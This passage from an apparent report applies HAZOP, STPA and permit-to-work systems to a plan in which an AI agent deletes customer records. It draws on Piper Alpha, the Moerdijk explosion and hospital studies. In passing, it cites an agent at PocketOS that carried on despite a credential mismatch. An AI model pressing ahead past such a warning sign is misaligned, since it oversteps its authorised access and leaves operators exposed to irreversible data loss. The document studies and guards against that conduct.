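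With Tew and Bridges' two guide words, the team would ask only 12 questions about the six-step plan. But "done wrong" would have to cover the wrong server, the oversized selection and every mistake in timing, and the team would have to think of these unprompted. The longer list seems worth two hours for a short plan that ends in a permanent deletion. If a plan had hundreds of tool calls, the team would have to identify the dangerous steps before the HAZOP and closely study only those.

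### How many accident causes the method finds

The most direct estimate of coverage, the share of real hazards or accident causes that an analysis finds, is nearly forty years old. Suokas and Pyy (1988), in *Evaluation of the validity of four hazard identification methods with event descriptions*, collected descriptions of 51 accidents and disturbances at seven Finnish process plants and added 18 from a databank. They then judged which contributing causes each of four methods would have identified in a plant-wide analysis. The methods were HAZOP, action error analysis (for operators' mistakes), failure mode and effects analysis (for component failures) and a checklist-like tree of management oversights.

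Overall coverage was 0.55, so the methods would have missed almost half of the causes. Coverage was 0.66 for physical causes, 0.49 for human causes and 0.33 for management and information causes. The hardest causes to identify were maintenance errors, design errors and misdiagnosis of the process state.

These figures combine all four methods, so HAZOP alone may have done better or worse. They also rest on judgement, because nobody carried out the analyses. Someone who already knows how an accident happened may overestimate how easily a team would have foreseen it, which would make the true coverage lower. On the other hand, the count leaves out hazards that engineers removed after an earlier review found them, because those hazards never caused incidents.

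The breakdown by type of cause is probably more useful for agents than the average. The database plan has few physical parts that could break. Its hazards come from ambiguous instructions, broad permissions, programs that nobody mentioned and false beliefs about the state of the server. These are closer to the human and information causes, which had the lowest coverage. An agent that mistakes a production volume for a test copy makes much the same error as a plant operator who misreads the state of a reactor.

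American accident investigations point to the same weakness. Kaszniak (2009), who worked at the US Chemical Safety Board, reviewed its investigations in *Oversights and Omissions in Process Hazard Analyses* to examine why hazard analyses had fallen short. Kaszniak concluded that continued misapplication of the techniques left hazards "either undetected or unappreciated", more than fifteen years after regulation had made such analyses compulsory for many dangerous processes. According to MacGregor's *Results Matter*, the review covered 21 major incidents between 1998 and 2008, which killed 39 people and injured 282. By MacGregor's count, the most common failing in the analyses was not identifying a credible cause.

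Kaszniak's review of a set of accidents shows that missed causes contribute to real disasters, but it cannot show how many hazards the analyses caught. Kaszniak blames misapplication of the analyses, whereas MacGregor, who promotes a rival method, complains that the industry usually blames the people and rarely HAZOP itself.

A HAZOP's results probably depend heavily on the people doing it. Rushton and colleagues consider the guide words' coverage of possible deviations high, but add that a team may still miss a cause or consequence of a deviation it is discussing. *Assessing the completeness of safeguard identification in hazards and operability (HAZOP) studies* (2025) compared the safeguards listed in 16 HAZOPs of similar Indonesian oil and gas facilities with those on the engineering drawings. The share of the safeguards on the drawings that teams had listed varied significantly with the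 leader's experience. A hazard that no drawing shows is presumably harder to find than these safeguards were.

### Why a second review adds less than expected

If one review finds 55% of the causes, a natural remedy is to hold a second. Suppose the second review also finds 55%, and that missing a cause the first time has no bearing on missing it again. The chance that at least one review finds a given cause is then:

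1 − (1 − 0.55)² = 1 − 0.45² ≈ 0.80

Crawley uses the same reasoning within a single HAZOP, because the same problem often comes up under two different guide words. If S is the team's chance of finding a cause each time and F is its chance of missing it, the chances of finding the cause twice, once or never are S², 2SF and F². With S at 0.55, the team would find about 30% of the causes twice, 50% once and 20% never. Rushton and colleagues also see this repetition as a strength, but warn that it can make meetings tedious and people less interested in suggesting causes.

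The figure of 0.80 holds only if the misses are independent, and they rarely are, partly because some causes are much harder to find than others. If half of the causes are easy, with a 90% chance of discovery in any review, and half are hard, with a 20% chance, the average is still 55%. But two separate teams would find 99% of the easy causes and only 36% of the hard ones, for a total of 67.5%. Because extra reviews mostly find the easy causes again, even five teams would find only about 84% of all the causes, compared with 98% if every cause had the same 55% chance.

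Reviewers may also work from the same incomplete description. Crawley describes a valve on a refrigeration system that was supposed to let oil drain out and keep air from getting in. Its spring was so strong that no oil could drain. The symbol on the drawing didn't show the type of valve, so a second team with the same drawing would have been no more likely to notice the problem. At PocketOS, a reviewer who relied on the founder's understanding of the access token would have made the same mistake.

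Reviewers can also share a false belief. Leveson's *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* describes a 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands. Operators were restarting a reactor after replacing its catalyst and warmed it with ethylbenzene. Everyone involved believed that ethylbenzene could not react with the catalyst. Early tests had supported this, but nobody repeated them after the catalyst's composition changed. If people with the same belief had done another HAZOP, they would probably have dismissed a runaway reaction as impossible.

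A second review is most useful when it differs from the first, for example by consulting other documents or people who have run the system. Asking the same language model to review an agent's plan twice probably adds little, because both reviews draw on the same training and the same plan.

### Leveson's critique and STPA

Leveson, an engineer at MIT, thinks that better reviewers would solve only part of the problem. In Leveson's account, HAZOP and other methods of its generation assume that accidents come from component failures or from deviations that lead to them. Many modern accidents instead involve components that work as their designers intended but are dangerous in combination. Software is the clearest case because it doesn't wear out. It usually causes harm by following its instructions in a situation its developers didn't foresee.

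At Moerdijk, for example, liquid in a separation vessel rose above its limit as the unexpected reaction produced gas. An automatic system then worked as designed and closed the route to the flare, where the plant burns off waste gas, to keep liquid out. This also trapped the gas. The pressure rose too fast for the relief valves, and the reactor exploded.

The database example has a similar problem, because neither the agent nor the clean-up program departs from its instructions. A team can find this problem using the guide word "as well as", but only if somebody thinks of a second program that is working correctly.

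Leveson's alternative is STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), which treats safety as a matter of keeping a system within limits. The analysis has four stages:

1. The people with a stake in the system agree on the losses they want to prevent and the hazardous states that could lead to them.
2. The analysts draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what gives commands to what and what information comes back.
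3. They look for commands that could be unsafe.
4. They work out why somebody or something might give an unsafe command, or why a safe one might not have its intended effect.

In the third stage, the analysts consider four ways in which a command can be unsafe. For the agent's command to delete records, these are:

- **Given when it shouldn't be.** The agent deletes records that have no usable copy.
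- **Withheld when it is needed.** The agent never frees any space, and the database stops when the disk fills up.
- **Mistimed or out of order.** The agent deletes before the check has finished, or after an employee has changed a record.
- **Held for the wrong duration.** The deletion stops halfway and leaves invoices without customers, or runs so long that it blocks new orders.

The HAZOP guide words cover most of this list. "No" covers a withheld command, the four time words cover mistiming, and "more" and "less" can cover duration. The main difference is in the diagram and the fourth stage, where analysts examine what the agent believes and where that belief comes from.

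Suppose the checking program compares the archive with a list of the records the agent copied, instead of the records it selected. If a batch fails to copy, its records will be missing from both the archive and the list. The program then reports no errors, and the agent concludes that the copy is complete and deletes everything it selected. A HAZOP team applying the guide word "part of" to step 3 might well note the check as a safeguard and move on. In STPA, the analysts have to ask how the agent could wrongly believe the copy is complete, which leads more directly to the problem with the list.

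STPA still depends on what its analysts know. They can include the clean-up program in the diagram only if someone tells them about it. And if nobody at Moerdijk doubted that the catalyst was safe, using a different diagram might not have led them to question it.

### The evidence for each method

Leveson's strongest evidence is a 2022 comparison by Jamal and colleagues at a fertiliser plant. A qualified HAZOP team had studied the plant's carbon dioxide removal system before it went into operation and produced 436 actions. A hydrogen fire later occurred, partly because a valve lacked a shut-off function that the team had not identified as necessary. A separate team, which knew nothing about the incident, then applied STPA to the design information available before operation. According to Leveson, this team anticipated the causes of the incident and the changes that would have prevented it,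 with less than half the people and in less than half the time.

The result is impressive but covers a single system. The choice of system also favoured STPA, because the HAZOP had already missed the incident, so STPA couldn't do worse on it. A fairer test would apply both methods to many systems before anyone knew which would have accidents. Leveson, who developed STPA, acknowledges that scientific comparisons in the process industry are only beginning and calls HAZOP "a very powerful hazard analysis technique".

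HAZOP's defenders can point to hazards it has found. Crawley describes a 1984 HAZOP study of drilling on the Clyde platform in the North Sea. The team realised that a rush of gas could blow out the liquid seal in a degasser, a vessel that separates gas from drilling mud, and the designers made the seal deeper. In 2010, the seal in the Deepwater Horizon rig's degasser blew out and released gas into the drilling area. That degasser was a standard model, and nobody had designed its seal for the conditions at the well. Crawley believes that the Clyde findings could have reduced the damage, though nobody can test that.

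Crawley also argues that HAZOP need not be a mechanical exercise. A good leader replaces "no flow" with a concrete question, such as what would happen if this pump stopped, then asks what else could have the same effect. The leader also watches for signs of unspoken disagreement, such as a raised eyebrow or a slight shake of the head. By this account, many of the method's failures come from reciting the guide words without thinking about the plant.

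The example closest to an agent's plan is in the third edition of the *HAZOP Guide to Best Practice*, by Crawley and Tyler (2015). They prepared it after a fatal accident at a batch plant where workers followed a written procedure, and included a HAZOP of a procedure as a demonstration. The study unexpectedly found that the original procedure was dangerous.

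## Permit-to-work: authorising a job under stated conditions

A hazard analysis gives a company a list of safeguards. On a large site, somebody also has to confirm that the safeguards are in place when work starts and that no other crew is about to undo them. This is the purpose of a permit-to-work system. The main British reference is *Guidance on permit-to-work systems* (HSG250, 2005), published by the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the workplace safety regulator. It gives the petroleum and chemical industries principles for assessing their existing systems or developing new ones.

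A permit form may have a space for hazards, but somebody has to identify them first, usually through a job safety analysis. If the analysis missed a hazard, the permit authorises the job with that hazard still present. HSE's *Why are permit to work systems important?* warns that a permit is no substitute for a risk assessment and does not make a job safe by itself.

### The life of a permit

Suppose a fitter at a chemical plant needs to replace a leaking seal on a pump that moves solvent. The fitter's supervisor requests a permit, giving the pump's number and describing the work. A precise request keeps the crew from opening the wrong pump or doing work that nobody has reviewed. *A Survey of Permit-to-Work Systems and Forms* (Riley and Weyman, 1995) found that some permits described the job only as "maintenance work" and that many gave its location in equally general terms.

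Whoever prepares the permit then reviews the hazards, ideally with the job safety analysis at hand. Solvent vapour could catch fire, the motor could start while the fitter's hands are inside, and liquid could still be under pressure in the pipe. The permit lists these hazards and the safeguards against them, so that the fitter knows about them before starting work.

Next, an operator isolates the pump by closing and locking the valves on both sides, draining the liquid and locking off the electricity. The locks keep other people from undoing the isolation while the fitter is working. The operator then tries to start the pump to check that the electrical isolation works. A closed valve can still leak, so for more dangerous contents the operator may close two valves and open a drain between them, or bolt a solid plate across the pipe.

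The person issuing the permit must also check for conflicts with other jobs, such as welding near the solvent vapour. Another crew might be relying on the same closed valve, and whichever crew finishes first might open it. To spot these conflicts, the issuer must know about every job that could affect the pump, including work in neighbouring areas that share its pipes.

A named authority who knows the plant then signs the permit, so that a crew in a hurry does not decide alone that the job is safe. The crew's leader signs to accept the conditions, which is a last chance to clear up misunderstandings before work starts.

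The permit also has a time limit, because conditions change. In 1989, hot ethylene escaped from a polyethylene plant while workers were clearing a blockage and exploded, killing 23 people. Operators had prepared the equipment several days before the maintenance team was ready to start. In the meantime, somebody removed the lock and reconnected the air lines that operated the isolation valve, and the valve opened. Iliffe, Chung and Kletz, in *More Effective Permit-to-Work Systems*, argue that issuing the permit only when the team was ready would have left no opportunity to undo the isolation.

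If the fitter needs a part that is not in stock, the supervisor suspends the permit. The pump is in pieces, so it has to stay isolated and the operators have to know that they can't use it. If the shift ends before work resumes, the outgoing supervisor explains this to the incoming one, preferably face to face. Otherwise the new shift may think the pump is ready to run.

When the job is finished, the fitter hands the pump back by signing that the work is complete. An operator inspects the pump and removes the locks, and the authority then closes the permit. Without this hand-back, somebody could start a pump that has no seal.

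### Two permits on Piper Alpha

On 6 July 1988, an explosion on Piper Alpha, an oil and gas platform in the North Sea, started a fire that led to 167 deaths. Lord Cullen's public inquiry sat for 180 days but could identify only the most likely cause, because most of the physical evidence was at the bottom of the sea and no senior manager from the platform had survived. Macleod and Richardson summarise the inquiry's findings in *Piper Alpha*.

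The platform had two pumps, A and B, for condensate, a flammable liquid that was mostly propane. On the day of the explosion, pump A had two permits. One was for maintenance on the pump itself, which workers had isolated but not yet begun to repair. The other was for the pump's relief valve, which protects it from excess pressure. A crew had removed the valve for testing and bolted a metal plate, called a blind flange, over the open pipe, but nobody had tested the flange for leaks.

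The valve was ready to be refitted that evening, but no crane was available to lift it (Scott and Bunn, Loss Prevention Bulletin, 2018). The supervisor suspended the permit until the next day and returned it to the control room without telling the operators about the state of the job (Center for Chemical Process Safety, *Piper Alpha Case History*, 2005).

At about 9.45 p.m., pump B stopped, and the operators could not restart it. They knew that pump A was out of service but that its maintenance had not started, so bringing it back seemed reasonable. They did not know that the relief valve was missing. People had discussed the pump at the shift handover but not the valve, and no one had noted it in the logs. The National Academies' *The Piper Alpha and the Deepwater Horizon* (2018) includes the account of an electrician who had arrived that day for the night shift. The electrician had received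 no safety induction and did not know that relief valves were away for recertification.

The operators had little chance of discovering the problem themselves. The valve's location was one floor above the pump and about 15 metres away. The two permits did not refer to each other and were probably kept in different places. Even visiting the safety office might not have helped, because staff there filed suspended permits by trade instead of location.

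The inquiry concluded that the operators probably restarted pump A and that condensate leaked from the loose flange. As little as 30 kilograms may have escaped before it ignited at about ten o'clock.

The most direct failures were in suspension and handover. The company's procedure required maintenance and operations staff to inspect the site and sign off permits together. But they had to do this at the busiest time of the day, when the operators were doing their own handover, so maintenance staff had got used to signing alone and leaving the permits behind. The lead operators did not go through the suspended permits at the change of shift.

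Better isolation could have made up for this. To restart pump A, the operators only had to reconnect its electricity and open two unlocked valves. A lock that stayed on until the relief valve was back in place would probably have prevented the restart, even though nobody in the control room knew about the second permit.

The permit failure explains the leak better than the number of deaths. The platform's fire pumps were on manual control, a routine precaution to protect divers in the water, and nobody could reach them through the smoke. Gas pipelines from other platforms then ruptured and fed the fire.

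Ten months earlier, a worker had died on the platform in an accident that exposed weaknesses in both permits and handovers. Occidental, the operator, pleaded guilty in the resulting court case but did not substantially improve the permit system. Its managers never reviewed the system independently, and assumed it had no problems because the safety staff responsible for monitoring it reported none. The inquiry found that the permit procedure was inadequate, that people did not follow it, that they lacked adequate training and that nobody monitored it.

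### What the accident figures leave out

The usual source for industry-wide figures is HSE's 1987 report *Dangerous Maintenance*, which found that 30% of reported incidents in the British chemical industry involved maintenance. An inadequate or missing permit system played a part in 20% of those, or about 6% of all reported incidents. *Permit-to-work systems* (1998), a notice in a trade journal, describes the lack of adequate permit systems as the largest single cause of the maintenance accidents.

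Estimates of the share of accidents that involve maintenance vary. Iliffe and colleagues found just over 700 maintenance-related accidents among 5,000 in the Institution of Chemical Engineers' database, or about 14%, less than half of HSE's figure. They attribute most of these accidents to errors in preparing the equipment or handing it over, which a permit is supposed to prevent.

*Classification of Human Failure in Chemical Plants* examines accidents in South Korea from 2010 to 2017 and finds that in many of them the company had skipped the risk assessment and issued no permit.

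All of these figures come from accident reports, with no comparison group of similar jobs that ended safely. Without one, they can't show how much a good permit reduces the risk. Let *a* be the share of maintenance accidents with a defective or missing permit, and *p* the share of all comparable maintenance jobs with the same fault. The risk of an accident on a job with the fault, relative to a job without it, is:

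relative risk = (a ÷ p) ÷ ((1 − a) ÷ (1 − p))

HSE's figure gives *a* = 0.2, but nobody seems to have measured *p*, the share of all jobs that have the fault. If *p* is 5%, jobs with the fault are almost five times as dangerous as jobs without it. If *p* is 20%, they are equally dangerous. If *p* is 40%, jobs with the fault are safer, perhaps because crews take more care when they know the paperwork is poor, or because companies are laxest about permits for minor jobs.

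Accident reports are good evidence of how permits fail. The Piper Alpha inquiry traced a plausible sequence of events from a suspended permit to a leak, and we don't need a comparison group to see that a lock could have prevented the leak. But the reports are poor evidence of how many accidents permits prevent, since they don't include jobs that went well because of a permit.

### How companies use their permits

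Riley and Weyman's survey gives some idea of how common the faults are. They collected permit forms from 19 British chemical companies with fewer than 250 workers and interviewed 50 managers, supervisors and fitters. Of the forms, 95% had a section for precautions, but only 20% had one for identifying hazards. At the other companies, the issuer often identified hazards mentally, relying on experience to ask enough "what if?" questions.

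In 70% of responses, the permit did not address conflicts between jobs. A third of interviewees said permits covered the whole day. Seventeen of the companies had a hand-back procedure, but people frequently ignored it, and some fitters went home with permits still in their pockets. A third of interviewees had received no training on permits.

The survey also asked fitters what they would do if a job needed different work from what the permit described. Just over half said they would check with their supervisor, while 35% said they would probably carry on and do whatever was needed. Few supervisors or managers expected fitters to carry on. The agent at PocketOS similarly carried on when it met the credential mismatch.

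Requiring too many permits can also cause problems. Five of the companies required one for every job, including changing light bulbs. Riley and Weyman think this discredits the system because workers come to see permits as an obstruction. The most common complaint was delay, partly because issuers were hard to find. HSE advises companies to spread the work out or add issuers at busy times, such as the start of a shift. The same pressures are likely wherever people have to approve agents' actions one by one.

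The survey is small, more than thirty years old and based on what people said about their own workplaces. Scott and Bunn describe more recent practice in the oil and gas industry and think most permit systems generally work as designed, but they still often find hand-back signatures missing. They also report that companies don't always lock valves during isolation and occasionally leave pipes open after removing a pump. They give no counts, but the last two faults closely resemble what happened on Piper Alpha.

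### Electronic permits

Some of these faults look easy to fix with a computer. Iliffe and colleagues observed in 1998 that crews using paper permits had traditionally coordinated related ones with a paperclip. They proposed software that would block a second permit for the same piece of equipment and remind users of other work nearby. It could also show each new shift a message about unfinished jobs and record that they had read it.

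A duplicate check would not necessarily have prevented the Piper Alpha leak. The pump and its relief valve were separate equipment on different floors, so the software would also have needed a record that the pump could not run safely without the valve. Finding conflicts requires information about how the parts of a plant are connected, which somebody has to enter and keep up to date.

Iliffe and colleagues built a prototype that connected permits to a database of past accidents. When a user filled in a permit to repair a liquefied petroleum gas pipe, the program displayed reports of similar jobs. In one, a worker had tested for gas at one end of a 20-metre pipe and found none, but gas further along ignited when grinding began. Such a report could remind a permit issuer of a hazard that the form alone would not. The researchers were still looking for a plant willing to try the system, so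 the paper can't show whether it prevented accidents.

They also worried that issuers who could sign from anywhere might stop visiting the site. A paper permit at least gives the issuer a reason to go and look at the pump. HSE also advises companies to train people in the permit process, not only in the software.

Newer systems record each permit from request to closure. *ISMS-CR* (2026) describes one for an Indian railway workshop that handles six types of permit and gives each permit a QR code. The system can automatically restrict other permits when someone reports an incident. However, *Integrated Digital Management System for Railway Workshops* (2026) reports that many such workshops still use paper forms and manual approval.

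The clearest gains from electronic permits are legible forms, faster searches and better records. These could plausibly reduce accidents too, but showing that would require comparing accident rates at similar sites with and without the software. Iliffe and colleagues themselves doubted that computers would do much about workers who ignore what a permit requires.

### A permit to delete the customer records

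In the database plan, listing the tables needs no permit, just as changing a light bulb shouldn't. Step 5, deleting the original customer records, is the obvious candidate. Suppose the agent has selected and copied 18,400 records, and the check in step 4 has passed. The permit might look like this:

| Part of the permit | Entry |
|---|---|
| Scope | Delete the 18,400 customer records on the attached list from the named production server. Delete nothing else. |
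| Hazard review | The job safety analysis and HAZOP actions are attached. Deleted records go into a 30-day hold. |
| Isolation | The agent gets a temporary account that can delete only from the customer table. The company withdraws the agent's access to all other tables, the archive and the backups. |
| Conflicts | The archive's Sunday clean-up must skip these records. No other job may change the customer table during the deletion. |
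| Issue | The owner of the customer data signs after examining a sample of the list and the result of the check. |
| Acceptance | The employee who requested the job signs and stays available while it runs. |
| Time limit | Saturday, 2 a.m. to 4 a.m. The temporary account stops working at 4 a.m. |
| Suspension and handover | If a batch fails or a record has changed since the check, the agent's access ends. The employee gives the next person on duty a list of what is gone and what remains. |
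| Hand-back | The database's own log shows 18,400 deletions, all on the list. The number of invoices is unchanged. A test restores 20 records from the archive. |
| Closure | The owner confirms this evidence and signs. The company removes the temporary account. |

The isolation is the most important entry, because it limits the damage even if the agent departs from its plan. But it may not protect everything it is meant to. Many databases can be set to delete a customer's invoices along with the customer, and this may happen even if the agent's account has no access to the invoices. To check, somebody should delete one customer from a test copy and count the invoices before issuing the permit, much as an operator tries to start a pump after locking off its electricity.

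By the time the company permanently erases the records after the 30-day hold, the people involved may have forgotten the details. The final erasure should therefore have its own permit, and this permit and the original one should refer to each other. Otherwise, an employee could erase the held records without knowing that the archive copy had since turned out to be faulty.

The permit would not protect against a wrong selection that its owner failed to notice. If the agent wrongly made its selection by the date customers joined, the list, the archive and the deletion log would still agree, and the owner could sign every part of the permit correctly.

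## What experts know that the worksheet does not hold

Before signing the deletion permit, the owner of the customer data might still look at the sample, recognise a firm that ordered last week, and realise that the selection is wrong. The permit has no instruction to look for that firm. Job safety analysis, HAZOP and permits all benefit from people who notice such things, and a check without those people may lose much of the methods' effectiveness.

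### Tacit knowledge

Tacit knowledge is what experienced people know and use but have not written down, and may be unable to state in full. Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, gives the example of a person who knows how to ride a bicycle but cannot explain how they keep their balance.

Polanyi's explanation is that people can describe what they attend to, but are unsure or ignorant of what they know only by relying on it to attend to something else. A cyclist, for example, watches the road and relies on the tilt of the bicycle and the pull of the handlebars without attending to either. Concentrating on one of those details doesn't solve the problem, because the detail gets its meaning from the whole activity.

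Coal miners call their expert knowledge of hazards "pit sense". *Introducing Site Sense* (Aboagye-Nimo and Raiden, 2016) quotes one description of it, in which miners know that a roof is bad from the sound, the smell, the heaviness of the air and a feeling of discomfort. A novice and a veteran could both follow a worksheet step such as "inspect the roof before entering" and get very different results.

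Aboagye-Nimo and Raiden also observed and interviewed experienced builders at seven small British firms. The builders called their knowledge common sense and struggled to define it. One doubted that anyone could teach it, then added that "you just have to keep pointing it out to people", which the researchers reasonably count as teaching. The sample is small, and everyone in it had at least 11 years' experience, so they may have had some reason to rate experience highly.

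### Work as imagined and work as done

Safety researchers also distinguish "work as imagined", the job as managers and procedures describe it, from "work as done", the job as people carry it out. The difference is well documented among nurses giving medicines. Debono, Greenfield and colleagues (2025), in *I know I shouldn't but …*, observed 91 full or partial shifts on six wards in two Australian hospitals. The official procedure is to wheel a computer to the bedside, check the patient and the drug, give the drug and sign for it at once.

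In practice, nurses sometimes gave a drug before the computer listed it as available and signed for it later. Some prepared medicines for several patients together and told the cups apart by writing bed numbers on alcohol wipes. Some left the computer at the door when treating infectious patients to avoid spreading germs, even though this made a medication error more likely.

An analyst working from the official procedure would probably not think of mixed-up cups, because the procedure allows only one patient's medicines out at a time. The computer's records would not fill every gap, since some give the wrong time for a dose. Asking the nurses might not help much either, because many were reluctant to discuss these practices, and some expected the hospital to blame them if anything went wrong.

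*When procedures meet practice in community pharmacies* points out that strictly following an inflexible procedure can make a task inefficient or even impossible.

### Where the methods need this knowledge

An analyst first needs this knowledge when deciding how finely to split a job. In the database plan, someone who has seen a large copy fail halfway would probably split the copying step into batches and ask what happens between batches.

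The list of steps also determines what the analysis leaves out. For *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods* (2014), Potts, Anderson and colleagues ran two hazard workshops at a London service for patients taking warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. Both workshops used a diagram of the steps under the service's control. Earlier investigations had identified communication with family doctors and other services as a key problem, but the participants largely missed it. One group asked whether patients understood their treatment, but set the topic aside because it didn't fit the structure of the analysis.

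In a HAZOP, the team also has to interpret the guide words. Rushton and colleagues note that some are ambiguous for certain equipment or actions, and that the analysis's completeness depends critically on how skilfully the leader and team interpret them. For step 3 of the database plan, copying the records to the archive, "reverse" could mean that the agent copies old data from the archive over the live table. An administrator who has restored a backup in the wrong direction would think of this immediately, but someone else might dismiss the combination as meaningless.

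The team then judges which causes are credible. Operating experience helps them estimate, for example, how easily a pipe blocks. But Rushton and colleagues warn that about fifteen years of satisfactory operation is not enough evidence that a serious fault is absent. If a failure happens at random once a century on average, the chance of seeing none in 15 years is about 86%. An administrator's statement that they have "never seen that happen" may also be weak evidence.

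Finally, experts know the oddities of their own workplace. In *Daily work variability in falls prevention of hospitalized patients*, a nurse explains that the call bell wires are too short, so staff tie on a compress to lengthen them. An analyst who had never visited the ward would probably assume that patients could reach the bell.

### Whether two teams find the same hazards

If the procedure did most of the work, two competent teams would find much the same hazards. Suokas (1985), in *On the reliability and validity of safety analysis*, tested this in a Finnish dissertation. Analysts independently studied the same object using HAZOP or work safety analysis, a method similar to job safety analysis. Suokas measured their agreement as:

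reliability = hazards one team found ÷ hazards all the teams found between them

Suppose two teams each find 75 hazards, 50 of them the same. Together they have found 100, so each team's reliability is 75%, even though both teams found only 50 of the same hazards. The measure also ignores any hazard that every team missed.

Caseley, Guerra and Froome report in *Measuring Hazard Identification* that HAZOP's reliability for hazards reached 100% in only one of three experiments. It fell as low as 50% when Suokas included deviations and "determining factors", which are lasting conditions that make accidents more likely. The teams seem to have agreed more about what could cause harm than about how it would happen. This matters because a safeguard usually has to interrupt a particular sequence of events.

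Caseley and colleagues report that in Suokas's experiment, HAZOP found 89% of the hazards within its scope that the experiment as a whole had identified, and 71% of those in accident reports. The 71% is higher than the 55% in Suokas and Pyy's later study, but that study combined four methods and counted contributing causes of different accidents. Experience did not always help, since the most experienced analyst in one of Suokas's cases found the fewest hazards.

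Suokas attributes many of the omissions to search procedures that resemble "a heuristic rather than an algorithmic procedure". A heuristic directs people's attention, but unlike an algorithm, its results depend on who carries it out. HAZOP's guide words always produce the same questions, but it has no comparable rule for answering them. Suokas regards these results only as a basis for further research because time and resources were limited.

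Later comparisons also found that teams list different hazards. Caseley and colleagues compared the hazard lists of two contractors competing for a British defence contract. Both had the same requirements and used HAZOP, checklists and experience from similar projects. Halfway through, one contractor had listed 45 hazards and the other 33, with 22 in common. One had missed excessive vibration, and the other inadequate ventilation.

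To estimate how many hazards both contractors had missed, the researchers borrowed a formula that biologists use to count animals:

estimated total = (hazards on list A × hazards on list B) ÷ hazards on both lists

At the halfway point, this gives 45 × 33 ÷ 22, or about 68 hazards, of which the contractors had found 56 between them. By the end, the lists had 40 and 41 hazards with 35 in common, for an estimated total of 47, of which they had found 46. The estimate is too low if both teams mostly found the easy hazards. A different assessor matched the hazards the second time, so more generous matching may explain some of the improvement.

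Even when the contractors identified the same hazard, they often disagreed about its severity. They gave the same rating to 23 of the 35 shared hazards. For two hazards, one contractor chose "negligible" and the other "catastrophic". Differences between their designs explained some of the disagreements.

At the warfarin service, Potts and colleagues formed two groups of five people with matching professions. One group used SWIFT, a "what if" method with guide words, and found 61 risks. The other used a healthcare version of failure mode and effects analysis, in which people consider how each step could fail, and found 72. Only 17 of the 61 risks fully matched one on the other list, and another 11 partially matched. If partial matches count as half, the capture-recapture method used to count animals suggests that about 190 risks may exist, of which each group found about a third.

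This doesn't show that the people caused the difference, because the groups also used different methods and one had six hours while the other had two. Matching the risks also took judgement, and the two researchers who did it agreed only moderately at first.

Teams at two hospitals in the same English trust both used failure mode and effects analysis to study how staff prescribe, give and monitor two antibiotics. Each team listed 50 possible failures, but only 17 appeared on both lists.

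Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, then compared the lists with three years of incident reports. Neither team had listed missed doses, the most commonly reported failure, which accounted for 7 of the 22 relevant incidents. Hospital staff presumably know that patients sometimes miss doses, so having knowledgeable people on the team does not guarantee that their knowledge gets onto the worksheet.

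### Meetings compared with lists from drawings

MacGregor compared HAZOP meetings with another way of finding causes, in which an analyst traces the material through a drawing of the plant and asks how each component could fail or what an operator could do wrong. The analyst can do much of this before anyone meets. MacGregor's first two cases were a heavy oil facility and a natural gas well. In each, a team had already held a HAZOP meeting, and the new list of causes came from the same drawings, without reference to the meeting's worksheets.

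After MacGregor removed duplicates, the meetings had produced 63% and 56% as many causes as the lists. The lists were particularly good for failures that an analyst can work out from a drawing, such as a control valve that sticks open while its bypass is also open. At the heavy oil facility, the meeting produced no causes involving a system-wide failure, such as a loss of power. The team also found fewer causes later in the meeting, possibly because they were tired or running out of time.

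Participants in the oil facility meeting still found five causes that were not on the list. These concerned equipment location, unusual maintenance problems and how often crews sent a cleaning device through a pipe. According to MacGregor, only operations or maintenance staff from the site could have identified them. The same was true of most of the extra causes at the gas well, but not of a few such as forest fires and hailstorms.

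MacGregor promotes the list method and judges HAZOPs against its results, so a HAZOP scores badly whenever the list is longer, whether or not the additional causes matter. A third case, a refinery unit, offers some evidence that they do. A full review of the unit using the list method produced 111 recommendations about causes that the HAZOP had missed, while the HAZOP produced only 27 about causes that the list review had missed. But nobody checked either set of recommendations against later accidents.

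The percentages are also a poor measure of the value of site knowledge. Five causes may be a small share of the total, but one of them could cause the next accident.

Site staff do not always volunteer what they know. At the refinery, the HAZOP team assumed the valves were in the positions shown on the drawings. MacGregor suggests that operators may not correct such an error because they are unsure, think another safeguard covers it, or have lost track of which valve the team is discussing. MacGregor's method includes sending someone to look at the valves, which requires less expertise than remembering their positions.

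### Whether experts' knowledge can be written down

Polanyi gives a reason to doubt that experts could write down everything they know. The experienced builders in Aboagye-Nimo and Raiden's study had more practical doubts. British construction workers need a card showing they have had training, including in safety, but these builders thought newcomers with cards still lacked site sense. Three of them believed the training gave newcomers preconceptions that made it harder to learn on the job. The researchers think people learn this kind of knowledge best by working closely with someone who has it.

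Researchers in knowledge elicitation try to draw out what experts know, usually by interviewing them and watching them work. The hospital study shows how productive this can be, although its main subject was how nurses felt about departing from procedure. Debono and colleagues mapped the official process for giving medicines, then followed nurses with the map and asked about each departure from it. They ended up with a long list of the kind of practices that official documents almost never include. The nurses could explain many of these practices once somebody had watched them and asked.

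The two sides are partly talking about different kinds of knowledge. "The wire on the call bell is too short" is a fact, and one sentence is enough to record it. Recognising a bad roof by its sound is a skill. A newcomer could learn from the miners' description that they should listen, but not which sounds indicate a bad roof. Much of what a hazard analysis needs from site staff is factual, such as where equipment is and how often crews clean a pipe, but deciding whether a cause is credible is closer to a skill.

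Even facts take a lot of work to collect. They go out of date, and nobody knows beforehand which ones will matter. Starting with what has already gone wrong can narrow the search. Suokas and Pyy recommended systematically collecting operating experience to supplement analyses made at the design stage. Shebl and colleagues concluded that teams probably need sources beyond their own experience. Both hospital teams would have remembered to consider missed doses if they had used an incident database.

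### What an agent could look up

Offices and data centres have their own local oddities. A server called "test" may have live customers on it, or another team may rely on a table that looks abandoned. Computers keep more records of such things than a mine does, so an agent could look up a good deal of what an experienced administrator remembers. For the database plan, it might start here:

| What an experienced employee knows | Where an agent could look | What the agent could still miss |
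|---|---|---|
| Which server is live | Connection settings and current traffic | A "test" server that one customer has used since an outage |
| Who relies on the customer table | The log of past queries | A report that runs once a year, or two teams sharing an account |
| What "older than seven years" means | Definitions of the two dates and earlier requests | Which date the employee had in mind |
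| Which records the company must keep | The register of legal holds | A hold that a lawyer agreed by phone this morning |
| What else changes the archive | The list of scheduled jobs | A clean-up run by the archive's supplier |

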